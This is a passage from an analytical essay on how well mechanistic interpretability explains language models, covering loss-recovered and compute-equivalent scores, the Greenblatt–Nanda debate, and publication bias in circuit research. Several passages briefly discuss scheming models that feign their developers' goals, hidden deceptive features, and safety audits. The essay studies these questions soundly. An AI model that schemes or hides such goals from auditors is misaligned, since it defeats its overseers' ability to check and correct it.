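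For these reasons, dividing the number of known successes by the total number of known successes and failures would not give a success rate. Tan's search for refusal circuits is probably more typical of failed projects than the work in DeepMind's five posts, and it is on record only because he decided to explain why he was leaving.

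## Measuring how much of a model has been explained

Researchers can also grade an explanation by degree, rather than just count it as a success or failure. They replace the part of the model it describes with the explanation and measure how much of the model's performance remains. The percentages they report range from about 10% to 98%, but these can't be ranked because they measure such different things.

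### Loss recovered

The usual measure is loss recovered, the share of the performance lost by ablating a component that returns when an explanation takes its place:

loss recovered = (loss when ablated − loss with the explanation) / (loss when ablated − loss of the full model)

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, and ablating one of its layers raises the loss to 10.0. If researchers instead replace that layer with a program that does what they think the layer does, the loss is 3.7. The explanation recovers 6.3 of the 7.0 points of loss that the ablation added, or 90%.

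This score depends heavily on the ablation. The same program would have scored 65% if a gentler ablation had raised the loss only to 5.0, and 30% if it had raised the loss only to 4.0. The more damage an ablation does, the easier it is to score well, since even a poor explanation avoids most of that damage.

Redwood Research chose a particularly harsh baseline for causal scrubbing, its strict test of explanations. The researchers shuffled the model's outputs among the inputs, then scored its answer to one question against the right answer to another. After this shuffling, a confident model scores worse than someone who can't see the question but knows how often each answer is right. Redwood chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. It also warned that the resulting percentage can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and is "not very meaningful as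 a fraction".

Redwood's test of a small bracket classifier shows that the percentage can be misleading. The model decides whether a string of brackets is balanced, with a loss close to zero. Shuffling its outputs raised the loss to 4.30. An explanation that combined several of the team's more detailed claims gave a loss of 1.22, which counts as 72% recovered. But 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have had a loss of 0.57, which counts as 87% recovered.

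One of the researchers later pointed out that some of their explanations did worse than such a constant guess, and said they should have included the comparison. The researcher still thought the explanations were meaningful, because the model is very confident and a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. The accuracy figures support this view. With the 72% explanation in place, the model classified 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would have been right 74% of the time.

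### Induction heads and copy suppression

In December 2023, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Nanda debated these measures in a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Nanda cited induction heads as evidence that models contain structure people can understand. Shlegeris replied that, by his favourite measure, "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of those heads.

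Nanda thought this was far too low and proposed a test. Researchers would replace the heads with Python code that does strict induction, then compare the result with that of replacing the heads' outputs with their averages. Shlegeris agreed that the code would do much better than 1%, and guessed 10–20%. Greenblatt said this seemed about right, given Redwood's results from causal scrubbing. The 10–20% figure is therefore two people's guess about a test Nanda had just proposed, and it refers to no particular model.

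Redwood's published measurement was higher. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLP layers. The researchers measured its loss only after certain tokens, chosen because induction is especially helpful there. The loss was 0.160 in the intact model and 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. Every percentage in the study is a share of that 0.053 gap.

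In the usual account, an induction head uses information from a previous token head to find what followed the current token last time, and copies it to the output. In this account, each of the head's three inputs depends on only one thing: what it looks for depends on the current token, what it finds on the previous token head, and what it copies on the token it attends to.

The researchers tested each claim by replacing everything that was supposed to be irrelevant with activity from another text. This preserved 51% of the loss difference for the claim about what the head looks for, 79% for the claim about what it finds, 90% for the claim about what it copies, and 35% for all three together. Some of the people who had discovered induction heads guessed roughly the right figure when the researchers described the experiment to them, so they already knew that the simple account was incomplete.

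The score rose as the researchers loosened the hypothesis. It reached 62% when they allowed for the average behaviour of other heads in the first layer, and 76% when they then allowed for matches that extend over the last three tokens. Letting several first-layer heads run without any restriction raised it to 91%, but they were dissatisfied with how unspecific the hypothesis had become. A more specific version scored 86%. Making a hypothesis less specific can always raise its score, and the hypothesis that everything in the model matters would score 100%.

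Even the strictest of these tests kept the real heads and only limited the information they received. Python code would also have to reproduce the heads' computation, which is a harder test, so a score below 35% is plausible.

Nanda's own best example was a single attention head, 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied in *Copy Suppression* (2023). The head is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, but they found that its function is more general. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers may predict "love" again. The head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely.

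McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's behavior this explains by removing everything else the head does. They let the head attend normally only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and used averages for the others. They kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the score of the token it attends to. The head kept 76.9% of its effect across a large sample of web text. On the 1% of the text where the head matters most, it kept 88.1%.

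Nanda described the 77% as loss recovered, but the paper uses KL divergence and counts only the head's direct effect on the output. The formula has the same form, with the full model's score set to zero. The choice of measure probably matters less here than the fact that, during the test, the head still computes how much attention each permitted token gets. McDougall and colleagues say they do not explain precisely when, or how strongly, the head acts.

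In a stricter version of the test, the head also had to look for words using only the part of its input that was relevant according to the explanation. Nanda said the score then fell to 30–40%. Shlegeris replied that he would not call this a complete explanation. The explanation is still an advance because it shows what a head does across ordinary text, not only in a set of templates. But Nanda presented it as the best example he knew of, and it covers only one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

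### Converting loss into training compute

Shlegeris had a more basic objection to loss recovered. Much of a language model's performance comes from easy things, such as basic grammar and common phrases. Measured from a baseline of averaged outputs, GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement in loss. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score very well without covering anything that makes it more capable than GPT-2.

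Greenblatt preferred to ask how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss as the explanation. Loss falls predictably as developers spend more compute on training, roughly according to

L = E + k × C^(−a)

where C is the compute, k and a are constants, and E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes because text is partly unpredictable. Subtracting E from both sides and dividing one model's equation by the other's gives the explanation's share of the original compute:

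share of compute = ((loss of the full model − E) / (loss with the explanation − E))^(1/a)

In the earlier example, the full loss is 3.0 and the explained loss is 3.7. If, for illustration, E is 1.69 and a is 0.154, the full model is 1.31 above the irreducible loss and the explained model is 2.01 above it. Dividing 1.31 by 2.01 gives about 0.65, and raising that to the power of 1/0.154, or about 6.5, gives about 0.06. The explanation that recovers 90% of the loss therefore performs like a model trained with about 6% of the compute.

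| Loss with the explanation | Loss recovered (ablated loss 10.0) | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6.50 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 4.61 | 77% | 0.5% |
| 3.70 | 90% | 6% |
| 3.35 | 95% | 21% |
| 3.07 | 99% | 71% |
| 3.007 | 99.9% | 97% |

The conversion is steep because the last small improvements in loss take the most compute. It is also sensitive to the constants. An exponent of 0.1 would change the 6% to 1.4%, and an exponent of 0.2 would change it to 12%. The main advantage of the formula is that it doesn't include the ablated loss, so researchers can't raise the score by choosing a more destructive ablation.

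The result means only that the two models perform equally badly on average. A full-sized model with a faulty explanation inserted might still reproduce obscure facts but handle commas poorly, while a model trained on 6% of the compute would more likely handle commas well but get obscure facts wrong.

The conversion also makes little sense when applied to one small part at a time. Suppose that ablating one head raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.01, and that an explanation recovers 77% of that increase. The loss is then 3.0023, equivalent to about 99% of the compute, but only because the rest of the model is still running normally. If researchers replaced all 144 heads with explanations of that quality and the errors simply added up, the loss would reach 3.33 and the equivalent compute would fall to 23%, with every MLP layer still unexplained.

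Errors may not simply add up. In Redwood's induction test, the three claims scored 51%, 79% and 90% when tested separately. Together they scored 35%, close to the 36% predicted by multiplying the scores and well above the 20% predicted by adding the shortfalls. Whether errors add or multiply, good explanations of separate parts can combine into a poor explanation of the whole.

### The argument for 99%

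Greenblatt used this reasoning to argue that the most ambitious uses of interpretability need explanations that recover about 99% of the loss. He estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% would perform no better than GPT-3.5, its weaker predecessor. His baseline was a predictor that uses only the frequencies of single words or word pairs. He called the number a ballpark figure that he still needed to check.

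If the estimate is right, an explanation that recovers 90% could cover only things that weaker and safer models also do. Whatever makes the stronger model dangerous could be in the unexplained part. Greenblatt was thinking especially of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while it pursues others. He doubted that even much better interpretability would give him strong evidence that a model was not scheming, because a huge program can behave in unforeseen ways even when every line makes sense.

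In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël (2023), *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Greenblatt described what success would look like. Researchers would divide a model into parts and be able to explain almost any randomly chosen part well enough to account for 90% of the training compute. In the example above, that would mean explaining about 99.7% of the loss. He allowed the explanations to be long, and expected at least 200,000 pages for a model with a trillion parameters.

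He thought the field was very far from this, because the scores were extremely bad even though "what people explain is extremely cherry picked". His example was the work on curve detectors, neurons in an image model that respond to curved lines at particular angles. He roughly estimated that the published explanation recovered about 50% of the loss, and that this corresponded to well under 10% of the optimisation that training had put into those neurons. The constants in the language-model example would not apply to an image model.

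Casper, by contrast, thought the same work left little room for doubt. He and Greenblatt could both be right. Researchers can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a neuron detects curves and still be unable to write a replacement that works nearly as well. The layers that use the neuron may depend heavily on exactly how it responds to faint, broken or overlapping curves, which the description "detects curves" does not specify.

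Picking parts of a model at random would remove one source of upward bias. We can't use the 77% for head 10.7 to predict the score for head 6.3, because McDougall and colleagues chose a head that already looked interesting. An average over 20 randomly chosen heads, including any that nobody could explain, would estimate the average for all 144. Greenblatt said that decent scores on random parts would persuade him that the field was much closer to success, even if each explanation took enormous labour.

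In the dialogue he suggested two versions of this test. Researchers could pick random features from a sparse autoencoder, put as much effort as they liked into explaining them in English, and report the equivalent compute. Or they could try to explain arbitrary components of GPT-2 Medium well enough that, if they applied the same approach to every component, the model would still match GPT-2 small. The second version is especially useful because GPT-2 small provides a natural pass mark. If the explained model performs worse than GPT-2 small, the explanation has lost at least as much performance as the extra size added.

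### Nanda's replies

Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling, but he did not accept that interpretability needs anything like 99%. He expects models to be big stacks of boring heuristics that interact in complicated ways, so he thought it would be very surprising to get that high. He said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if he became convinced that such a high figure was necessary.

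He thought a partial explanation could be useful if it covered an important part of a mechanism, or just the gist. Sam Marks, a reader of the dialogue, gave an example from image classification. Researchers had a rough idea of which attention heads in an image model dealt with texture, colour and location. They removed the heads most likely to rely on misleading cues, and the resulting classifier generalised as they wanted, even though they had not completely explained any of the heads.

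Greenblatt suspected that the task was easy enough for the model to do without a substantial part of itself, and that a simpler method might have done as well. The dispute over percentages then becomes a practical question of whether a rough explanation helps someone do a job better than the alternatives. If it does, its loss recovered hardly matters. DeepMind's later comparison of autoencoders with linear probes shows that the alternatives can be hard to beat.

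Nanda's second reply was that part of the missing performance may come from the ablation. Replacing a component's output with an average can disturb the step that rescales the model's vector and upset the balance between heads that normally cancel each other out. Replacing it with activity from another text can bring in information that makes no sense in the new context. Even if the researchers' explanation is right, the model then does badly because the ablation has put it in a state that never occurred in training.

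Shlegeris did not see why anyone should blame the ablation rather than the explanation. However, Redwood Research had published a similar warning that the average of a component's outputs may be a value the component never produces, so the rest of the model can respond to it unpredictably, and performance can rise or fall. This was one reason Redwood preferred to substitute the component's activity on other inputs.

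Greenblatt was open to letting the rest of the model adjust, either by retraining it with the explanation in place or by fitting a simple correction to the explanation's output. If performance recovered, the ablation had probably caused the drop. But retraining might also lead the other layers to compute what the explanation left out, making the explanation seem more complete than it is.

In the reply that bears most directly on the 99%, Nanda argued that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere. He cited a study which found that larger models differ from smaller ones mostly by predicting more tokens almost perfectly, though the study's models were far smaller than GPT-3.5. An average hides this difference, so an explanation could lose a little performance on every token and still include the abilities that matter.

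This is possible, but Greenblatt pointed out that the loss alone can't show whether it has happened. The obvious answer is to test explanations on tasks where the gap between models is large. In Greenblatt's example, GPT-4 might succeed on a set of programming problems 50% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 20%. An explanation that kept a 40% success rate would have to include something that GPT-3.5 lacks. He expected finding such an explanation to be about as hard as recovering 98% of the loss on web text, because writing a working program involves so much of the model.

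Shlegeris suggested a similar project for Nanda's students. They would find a task that a large model does far better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model, aiming to close 80% of the performance gap. Nanda was interested but not very hopeful. He thought multiple-choice questions might work, but noted that the answers probably depend on factual knowledge spread across many MLP layers, which is why his team's project on athletes failed.

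Two other readers disagreed about why high scores are hard to reach. Rohin Shah wrote that a circuit that recovers 99% of the loss has to include a large fraction of the model, and guessed that this is because models really are messy. John Wentworth thought the methods were just primitive. He wanted researchers to keep investigating whatever their explanation left out until they reached 99%, as scientists in other fields do. Shah answered that people had tried this and it was not enough.

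Nanda and Greenblatt disagreed less than their argument suggests. Nanda agreed that anyone who wants to list all of a model's features, and so rule out a deceptive one, would need to explain something like 99.9% of the model, and Greenblatt agreed that less ambitious uses need much less. Greenblatt's argument seems right for proving that something is absent, since a problem could be in the unexplained part. It is much weaker when a researcher wants to know how a model does one particular thing.

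### An autoencoder inside GPT-4

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied both kinds of measure to the same experiment. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity at a single point five-sixths of the way through the network. They then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activity.

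Compared with replacing the activity with zeros, the reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss. But the resulting loss was equivalent to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues considered the compute figure more natural and put the 98.2% in a footnote. They explained that setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction can score highly. (It removes everything that the earlier layers have computed.)

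The 10% figure is a 2024 result about GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since superseded, and it does not measure how much of the model anyone understood. It could understate that understanding because reconstruction errors may push later layers into unfamiliar states, as Nanda argued about ablations. It also overstates it in other ways. The autoencoder replaced the activity at a single point, while every layer before and after it ran as usual. The features in the reconstruction had their exact original strengths, and no one had to say what any of them meant.

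Replacing those strengths with predictions from written labels would almost certainly lower the score further. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well on a common automated test because the feature never fires without that word. But the label would also predict activity in "bus stop", where the feature doesn't fire. They warn that such errors get worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

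Larger autoencoders reconstruct activity more accurately. However, the trend fits the data much better if it includes some error that remains however large the autoencoder gets, perhaps because some of the activity is unstructured noise. Larger language models also need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy. A method that works fairly well on GPT-2 small will therefore leave more unexplained in a bigger model unless researchers enlarge the autoencoder too.

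Anthropic's attribution graphs avoid this loss of performance because their error nodes make them reproduce Claude's output on the prompt exactly, however little the features explain. This match is built into the method, so it can't be used to measure understanding.

### Why no single percentage exists

The table collects the figures from these debates. No two rows with different explanations share the same target, baseline and method.

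| Figure | What was explained | Baseline | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | Induction heads, as code for strict induction | Average output | A guess by Shlegeris |
| 35% | Two induction heads, at selected tokens | Activity from another text | Measured in a two-layer model |
| 77% | Copy suppression in head 10.7 | Average output | Measured by McDougall and colleagues, as KL divergence |
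| 30–40% | The same head, with a stricter explanation | Average output | Quoted by Nanda |
| About 50% | Curve detectors in an image model | Not stated | An estimate by Greenblatt |
| 72% | A bracket classifier | Shuffled outputs | Measured, but worse than a constant guess |
| 98.2% | One layer's activity in GPT-4, without labels | Zeros | Measured by Gao and colleagues, and equal to 10% of the compute |

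Agreeing on one baseline and one measure would make the figures easier to compare, but it would not settle what counts as an explanation. A complete copy of the model recovers all of the loss without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited features could similarly give every possible state of the network its own feature. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Any score has to be read together with how much the explanation simplifies the model, and there is no agreed way to put simplicity and accuracy on one scale.

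Counting components doesn't work either. The indirect-object circuit includes 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%, but it explains their roles for only one kind of sentence. One of them, head 10.7, was labeled a "negative name mover" until McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary text and found that its function isn't specific to names.

The percentage of loss recovered also weights every token equally, but safety problems may involve very few tokens. Suppose an explanation is perfect except that it misses a behaviour affecting one token in a million, and this omission adds 10 to the loss on that token. The average loss rises by 0.00001. In the worked example, the explanation would still recover more than 99.999% of the loss, even if the missing behaviour was what an auditor was looking for.

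## How selection biases estimates of interpretability

Loss recovered measures the quality of a finished explanation. To estimate how much of a language model researchers could explain, we also have to allow for the attempts they never reported and the behaviours they never tried to explain. The examples below use simple arithmetic to show how large those corrections could be. Nobody has measured the real values for circuit research, so the numbers are invented unless they come from a named source.

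### From attempts to publications

Let q be the share of circuit projects that succeed, s the chance that researchers write up a success, and f the chance that they write up a failure. The share of successes among the published projects is then

published success share = qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

Suppose that researchers start 400 projects, with q = 0.25, s = 0.8 and f = 0.05. They succeed 100 times and write up 80 of those successes. They fail 300 times and write up 15 of those failures. A reader finds 95 reports, of which 80, or 84%, are successes, although only one project in four worked. (This 0.25 is unrelated to the quarter of prompts that gave Anthropic's team satisfying insight.)

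Nissen, Magidson and colleagues use a formula of the same form in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* to study repeated tests of a single scientific claim. They note that only the ratio of the two publication chances matters. This is easier to see with odds, the number of successes per failure. The true odds in the example are 1 to 3. Successes are 16 times as likely as failures to be published, so the published odds are 16 to 3.

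Working backwards from the published share, P, gives

q / (1 − q) = P / (1 − P) × f / s

The table keeps P at 84% and s at 0.8, and changes only f.

| Chance that researchers write up a failure (f, invented) | True success rate (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 6% |

The same set of publications could therefore come from a field that nearly always succeeds or from one that nearly always fails. If the ratio of s to f were between 10 and 100, as Briggs and colleagues estimate for political science, q would be between 5% and 35%. There is no particular reason to think that circuit research has the same ratio. Nissen and colleagues think that researchers usually cannot estimate accurately how strong publication bias is in a field.

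If nobody publishes failures, the published share is 100% whatever q is. Scargle (1999) retells an ancient example in *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference*. Greek sailors who survived shipwrecks hung their portraits in a temple on Samothrace to thank Neptune. When someone offered the portraits as proof that the gods intervene, Diagoras of Melos asked where the portraits of the drowned were.

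Antidepressants are one of the few subjects where researchers can count the unpublished failures, because drug companies have to report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a drug approved, whether or not they publish them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's files with the journals. For four newer drugs, 15 of 30 trials were positive. All 15 appeared in journals as positive, and 7 of the 15 negative trials appeared as negative. In the notation above, q is 50%, s is 100% and f is 47%, which gives a published success share of 68%.

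For older antidepressants, f was only 11%. At that rate, successes would have made up about 90% of the published newer trials. More honest reporting can therefore make a field look less successful. If the share of failures among circuit papers rose over the next few years, it could mean researchers had become more candid rather than less able.

The formula also leaves out failures that are published as successes. Nissen and colleagues report that 5 of 24 negative trials of the older drugs appeared in journals as positive. The equivalent in circuit research is to present the few heads that made sense as if they were the explanation. If researchers did this with 30 of the 300 failed projects in the invented example, readers would see 110 apparent successes in 125 reports (88%), and 27% of those successes would not be real.

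### Inflated scores

Selection also affects how good the successes look. Suppose that faithfulness scores across all projects follow a bell curve with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, and that researchers publish only circuits that score above 70%. The mean of the published scores is

published mean = m + d × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

where m is the mean of all the scores, d is their standard deviation, and z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the cut-off. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of the curve above it. Scargle gives the same calculation for standardised results. Here z is 1, the fraction comes to 1.525, and the published mean is 80.5%. Only 16% of the projects reach the cut-off.

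The published mean is also almost useless for estimating the mean of all projects, because it mostly reflects the score researchers require before publishing. If the mean of all projects were 30%, the published mean would be 77.5%. Doubling the mean of all projects to 60% would raise the published mean only to 82.8%.

The interpretation of this inflation depends on why the scores vary. If every score is exact and circuits differ in quality, the 80.5% average is accurate for the published circuits but shouldn't be expected of others. If part of the variation is luck, such as a favourable sample of prompts, the published scores are too high even for the published circuits. Suppose that real differences have a standard deviation of 16 points and luck has one of 12, which together give the original 20. If the same tests were repeated on fresh prompts, the published circuits would then average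 about 70%.

In medicine the inflation has been much smaller than in this example. Turner and colleagues found that the average benefit of the older antidepressants, on a standard scale, was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals. For the newer ones it was 0.24 and 0.29, a difference that disappeared when the researchers included only clearly approved doses. Journals did publish some negative trials, whereas the invented cut-off excludes everything below 70%.

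Circuit researchers have no equivalent of the FDA's files to compare with. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a circuit "typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance", but cite no study for this range. If this range reflects their experience of published circuits, it describes the ones that met whatever standard their discoverers set. Barez, Wu and colleagues also complain that researchers often report results on carefully selected examples and may leave out failures and coverage statistics.

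### From studied to unstudied behaviours

Publishing every attempt would not fix the other problem, which is that nobody attempts most behaviours. Suppose that 5% of a model's behaviours are crisp, like identifying the indirect object, and that researchers can explain 60% of those but only 10% of the rest. The overall rate is

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10% = 12.5%

Suppose that researchers choose crisp behaviours for 90% of their projects. They will succeed in 55% of all projects, more than four times the 12.5% rate for the whole model, even if they report every result. If they instead publish successes and failures at the rates in the first example, 95% of the published results will be successes.

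About three-quarters of the 12.5% overall rate comes from behaviours that are not crisp. Explaining every crisp behaviour would raise the overall rate only to 14.5%, whereas explaining 30% of the non-crisp behaviours instead of 10% would raise it to 31.5%. Further success on tasks like acronyms therefore hardly changes the estimate.

There is very little evidence about the success rate for the rest. Greenblatt's unpublished work on "is" and "was" is a single failure, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%. Anthropic's figure of a quarter is based on many more attempts, but the team chose the prompts.

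The 5% is just as uncertain, because it depends on how we count behaviours. Closing a quotation mark is one behaviour, but a model may do it thousands of times a day. If the crisp 5% of behaviours accounted for 40% of the text that a model writes, the explained share would be 12.5% by behaviour and 30% by text. Someone worried about rare, dangerous behaviour would want a third weighting, in which closing quotation marks counts for almost nothing.

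### What selection models need

Other fields have worked on this problem for decades. Meta-analysis statistically combines many studies of one question, and selection models are the main way to correct for unpublished studies. A selection model describes both the results we would see if every study were published and the chance that each possible result gets published. Studies with a low chance of publication are under-represented in print, so they get more weight in the corrected estimate.

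Fewer unpublished failures are needed to produce a convincing false result than Robert Rosenthal's popular formula implies. The formula calculates how many unpublished null results it would take to cancel out a published finding, and a large number is taken to mean that researchers could hardly have hidden enough failures to matter. Scargle showed that the formula is wrong because it treats the unpublished studies as a neutral sample, although they are unpublished because their results came out low. He imagined 1,000 studies of an effect that does not exist, with only the 50 highest results published. Combined, those 50 have a p-value of about 10^−48. Rosenthal's formula implies that it would take about 78 unpublished studies for each published one to explain this away, but in this example there are only 19.

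To do better, we need to estimate how strongly publication depends on the result. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) describes two ways to do this.

One method uses replications. Suppose a team repeats every published experiment on a new sample and reports each repeat whatever the result. Without selection, the original and the repeat would be interchangeable, so pairs that go from significant to insignificant would be as common as pairs that go the other way. If 40 pairs go from significant to insignificant and 4 go the other way, significant results must have been 10 times as likely to be published. Using data from experimental economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published.

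The other way compares precise studies with imprecise ones. Small studies should scatter more widely than large ones around the same centre. If part of that scatter is missing, such as the small studies with weak results, the gap shows that results were selected. This works only if the true effects are unrelated to the precision of the studies. For research on minimum wages, Andrews and Kasy estimated that studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about 3 times as likely to be published as studies with insignificant results.

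Both methods give only the ratio of publication chances, which would be enough to find q in the formula above but not the number of projects researchers had abandoned.

Without such data, a statistician has to assume a selection process and work out what it implies. *A Generalized Publication Bias Model* (2008) divides studies into bands by the strength of their results. In its example, 60% of studies fall in a band with a 20% chance of publication, 30% in a band with a 40% chance, and 10% in a band with a 90% chance. About two studies then go unpublished for each one published. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (2021) describes another option, which is to assume that a certain share of studies was published, estimate the effect, and repeat with smaller and smaller shares to see how far the estimate moves. The table of values for f is a crude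 version of this. Scargle thought the true selection process "unknowable", and *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) notes that many researchers recommend trying several selection models, since nobody knows which is right.

Circuit research can't supply what these methods need, first because it has no common effect size. Turner and colleagues could put every antidepressant trial on one scale, and *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* presents a large public database of empirical results that makes similar comparisons possible across research fields. Barez and colleagues point out that circuit researchers use incompatible measures, partly because their circuits consist of different things, such as heads and MLP layers, features, or neurons. Even the indirect-object circuit has scores of 22%, 50%, 87% and well above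 100%, depending on the test. Papers also seldom report how much a score would change with another sample, although Méloux and colleagues recommend doing so routinely. Without this information, nobody can compare precise studies with imprecise ones.

There is also no register of attempted circuit analyses, so we can't calculate what fraction succeed. A regulator makes drug companies disclose their trials, but a researcher who gives up on a circuit doesn't have to tell anyone. Replications could partly make up for this, but most re-tests of circuits change the method, so a lower score may be due to the stricter test. Andrews and Kasy also warn that their approach may fail if researchers publish only the replications that debunk the original.

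Selection in circuit research may depend on something that papers don't report. In a field that relies on significance tests, publication depends largely on the p-value, which papers do report. But a circuit with a faithfulness of 95% can go unpublished because nobody could work out what its heads were doing, and no analysis of published faithfulness scores would detect that kind of selection.

Even a complete register would cover only the behaviours that researchers tried to analyse. To extend the result to a whole model, they would have to agree on a list of its behaviours and how much each should count.

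### What could push the other way

Selection can make a field's results look worse than they are. In studies of deworming and children's weight, Andrews and Kasy found that statistically insignificant results seemed more likely to be included, though their estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no selection. Several things could also make the published record of circuit research too pessimistic.

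Some past failures reflect the limits of older tools. Anthropic's first attribution graphs could not explain why Claude continued "Aunt" with "Sally", but a later method mostly could. Barez and colleagues describe a newer search technique that finds small, faithful circuits for single prompts, including complicated requests in everyday language. Earlier methods needed a set of similar prompts. If better tools turned 100 of the 300 failed projects in the first example into successes, the success rate would double to 50%. But researchers can find a circuit without being able to explain it, and stricter tests have also lowered the scores of some old successes.

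Researchers also stop studying easy cases once they have made their point. Redwood was less interested in close variations of known tasks, and a journal would probably not want another paper on a circuit that copies a word from earlier in the text. *Nothing's plenty* (2018), an article on physics education research, describes a similar "reverse file drawer", in which successful replications go unpublished and an effect looks less reliable than it is. If 60% of projects succeeded, but researchers published 20% of the failures and only 10% of the successes because the rest seemed too obvious, successes would make up 43% of the published projects.

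Hard behaviours may also attract the most effort. DeepMind's team spent months on factual recall because they expected it to be difficult, and Anthropic's team studied jailbreaks and a hidden goal. If such projects are common, the behaviours researchers attempt to explain are harder than average. The extra effort may offset this difficulty, however, since a team that works on one behaviour for half a year may succeed where an ordinary attempt would not.

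These effects are plausible, but there is more direct evidence for the opposite bias. Wang and colleagues said they chose a task they expected to explain, and Redwood published criteria for finding more such tasks. The published record therefore probably makes models look easier to explain than they are, though nobody can calculate by how much.

### Which claims selection affects

Unreported failures, however many there are, don't undermine the claim that a particular model contains a particular mechanism, because anyone can check that claim directly. Shi and colleagues did so when they tested published circuits one at a time.

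This holds only if the check is strict. If each of the 300 failed projects produced one wrong explanation, a test that lets through 1 wrong explanation in 1,000 would probably pass none of them, but a test that lets through 1 in 20 would pass about 15, and these would look like real successes. Selective reporting of re-tests can also mislead. In one of Nissen and colleagues' examples, a claim is false and only 20% of tests support it, but negative results are a tenth as likely to be published as positive ones. By their formula, 71% of the published tests would support the claim. An existence claim is therefore safest when researchers would also have reported a failed re-test.

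Comparisons between methods are partly protected from selection bias. If one search method beats another on the same four tasks, the choice of tasks doesn't make that result wrong, but the ranking could reverse on tasks that neither method's inventors would have picked.

Selection effects do weaken claims about what is typical. "Language models consist of understandable circuits" is a claim about all the behaviours in a model, but the evidence for it comes from a small and unusual set of behaviours. Sweeping pessimistic claims have the same problem. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that, of the findings from many interpretability projects, "none have stood the test of time". A single lasting discovery would refute that, and induction heads are a good candidate. Supporting the milder claim that most findings fade would require a representative sample, which the optimists also lack.

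Selection matters most for claims that circuit analysis is ready for safety audits, because auditors can't choose which behaviours they have to explain. Suppose an auditor has to explain 20 worrying behaviours in a new model. An auditor who took the published success share of 84% at face value would expect to explain about 17. If the behaviours are not crisp, and the true rate for such behaviours is 10%, the auditor will explain about 2. Barez and colleagues, many of whom work on interpretability for safety reasons, write that it is not clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that other methods handle badly.

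## Sampling and reporting practices that would reduce the bias

Researchers could use a rule fixed in advance to select which behaviours they try to explain. They could also keep count of every attempt and publish the outcome whether or not they found an explanation.

### Sampling behaviours by rule

The most direct way to remove bias from the choice of behaviour is to pick random positions in ordinary text and try to explain what the model predicts at each one. Greenblatt's proposal to explain randomly chosen parts of a model applies the same idea to components.

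The main drawback is the labour required. Estimating a success rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 attempts. At two weeks per attempt, that would occupy one researcher for nearly four years. Making 25 attempts would take about a year and give a margin of error of about 20 points, which is still precise enough to tell a true rate of 25% from the 84% that readers saw in the invented example of publication bias.

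Many randomly chosen predictions would be dull, such as a comma or the second half of a common word. They shouldn't take up the whole field's time, but an estimate needs only a modest sample. The sample also doesn't have to come from all text. Someone outside the team could list 200 behaviours that matter for safety, such as sycophancy, and the team could draw 25 of them at random. The result would apply only to that list.

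The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) partly addresses this bias through its choice of tasks. Mueller and colleagues included indirect object identification and arithmetic because many researchers had studied them. They added two other tasks because researchers had not studied them, reasoning that a field that keeps returning to the same tasks may improve only on those. One consists of multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and the other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions. Lieberum and colleagues had, however, already studied the multiple-choice format in Chinchilla.

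MIB also limits the choice of prompts and measures. It fixes which altered prompt is paired with each original and keeps a private test set that researchers can't see, so they can't adjust a method until it does well on the final test. For the indirect object identification task, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

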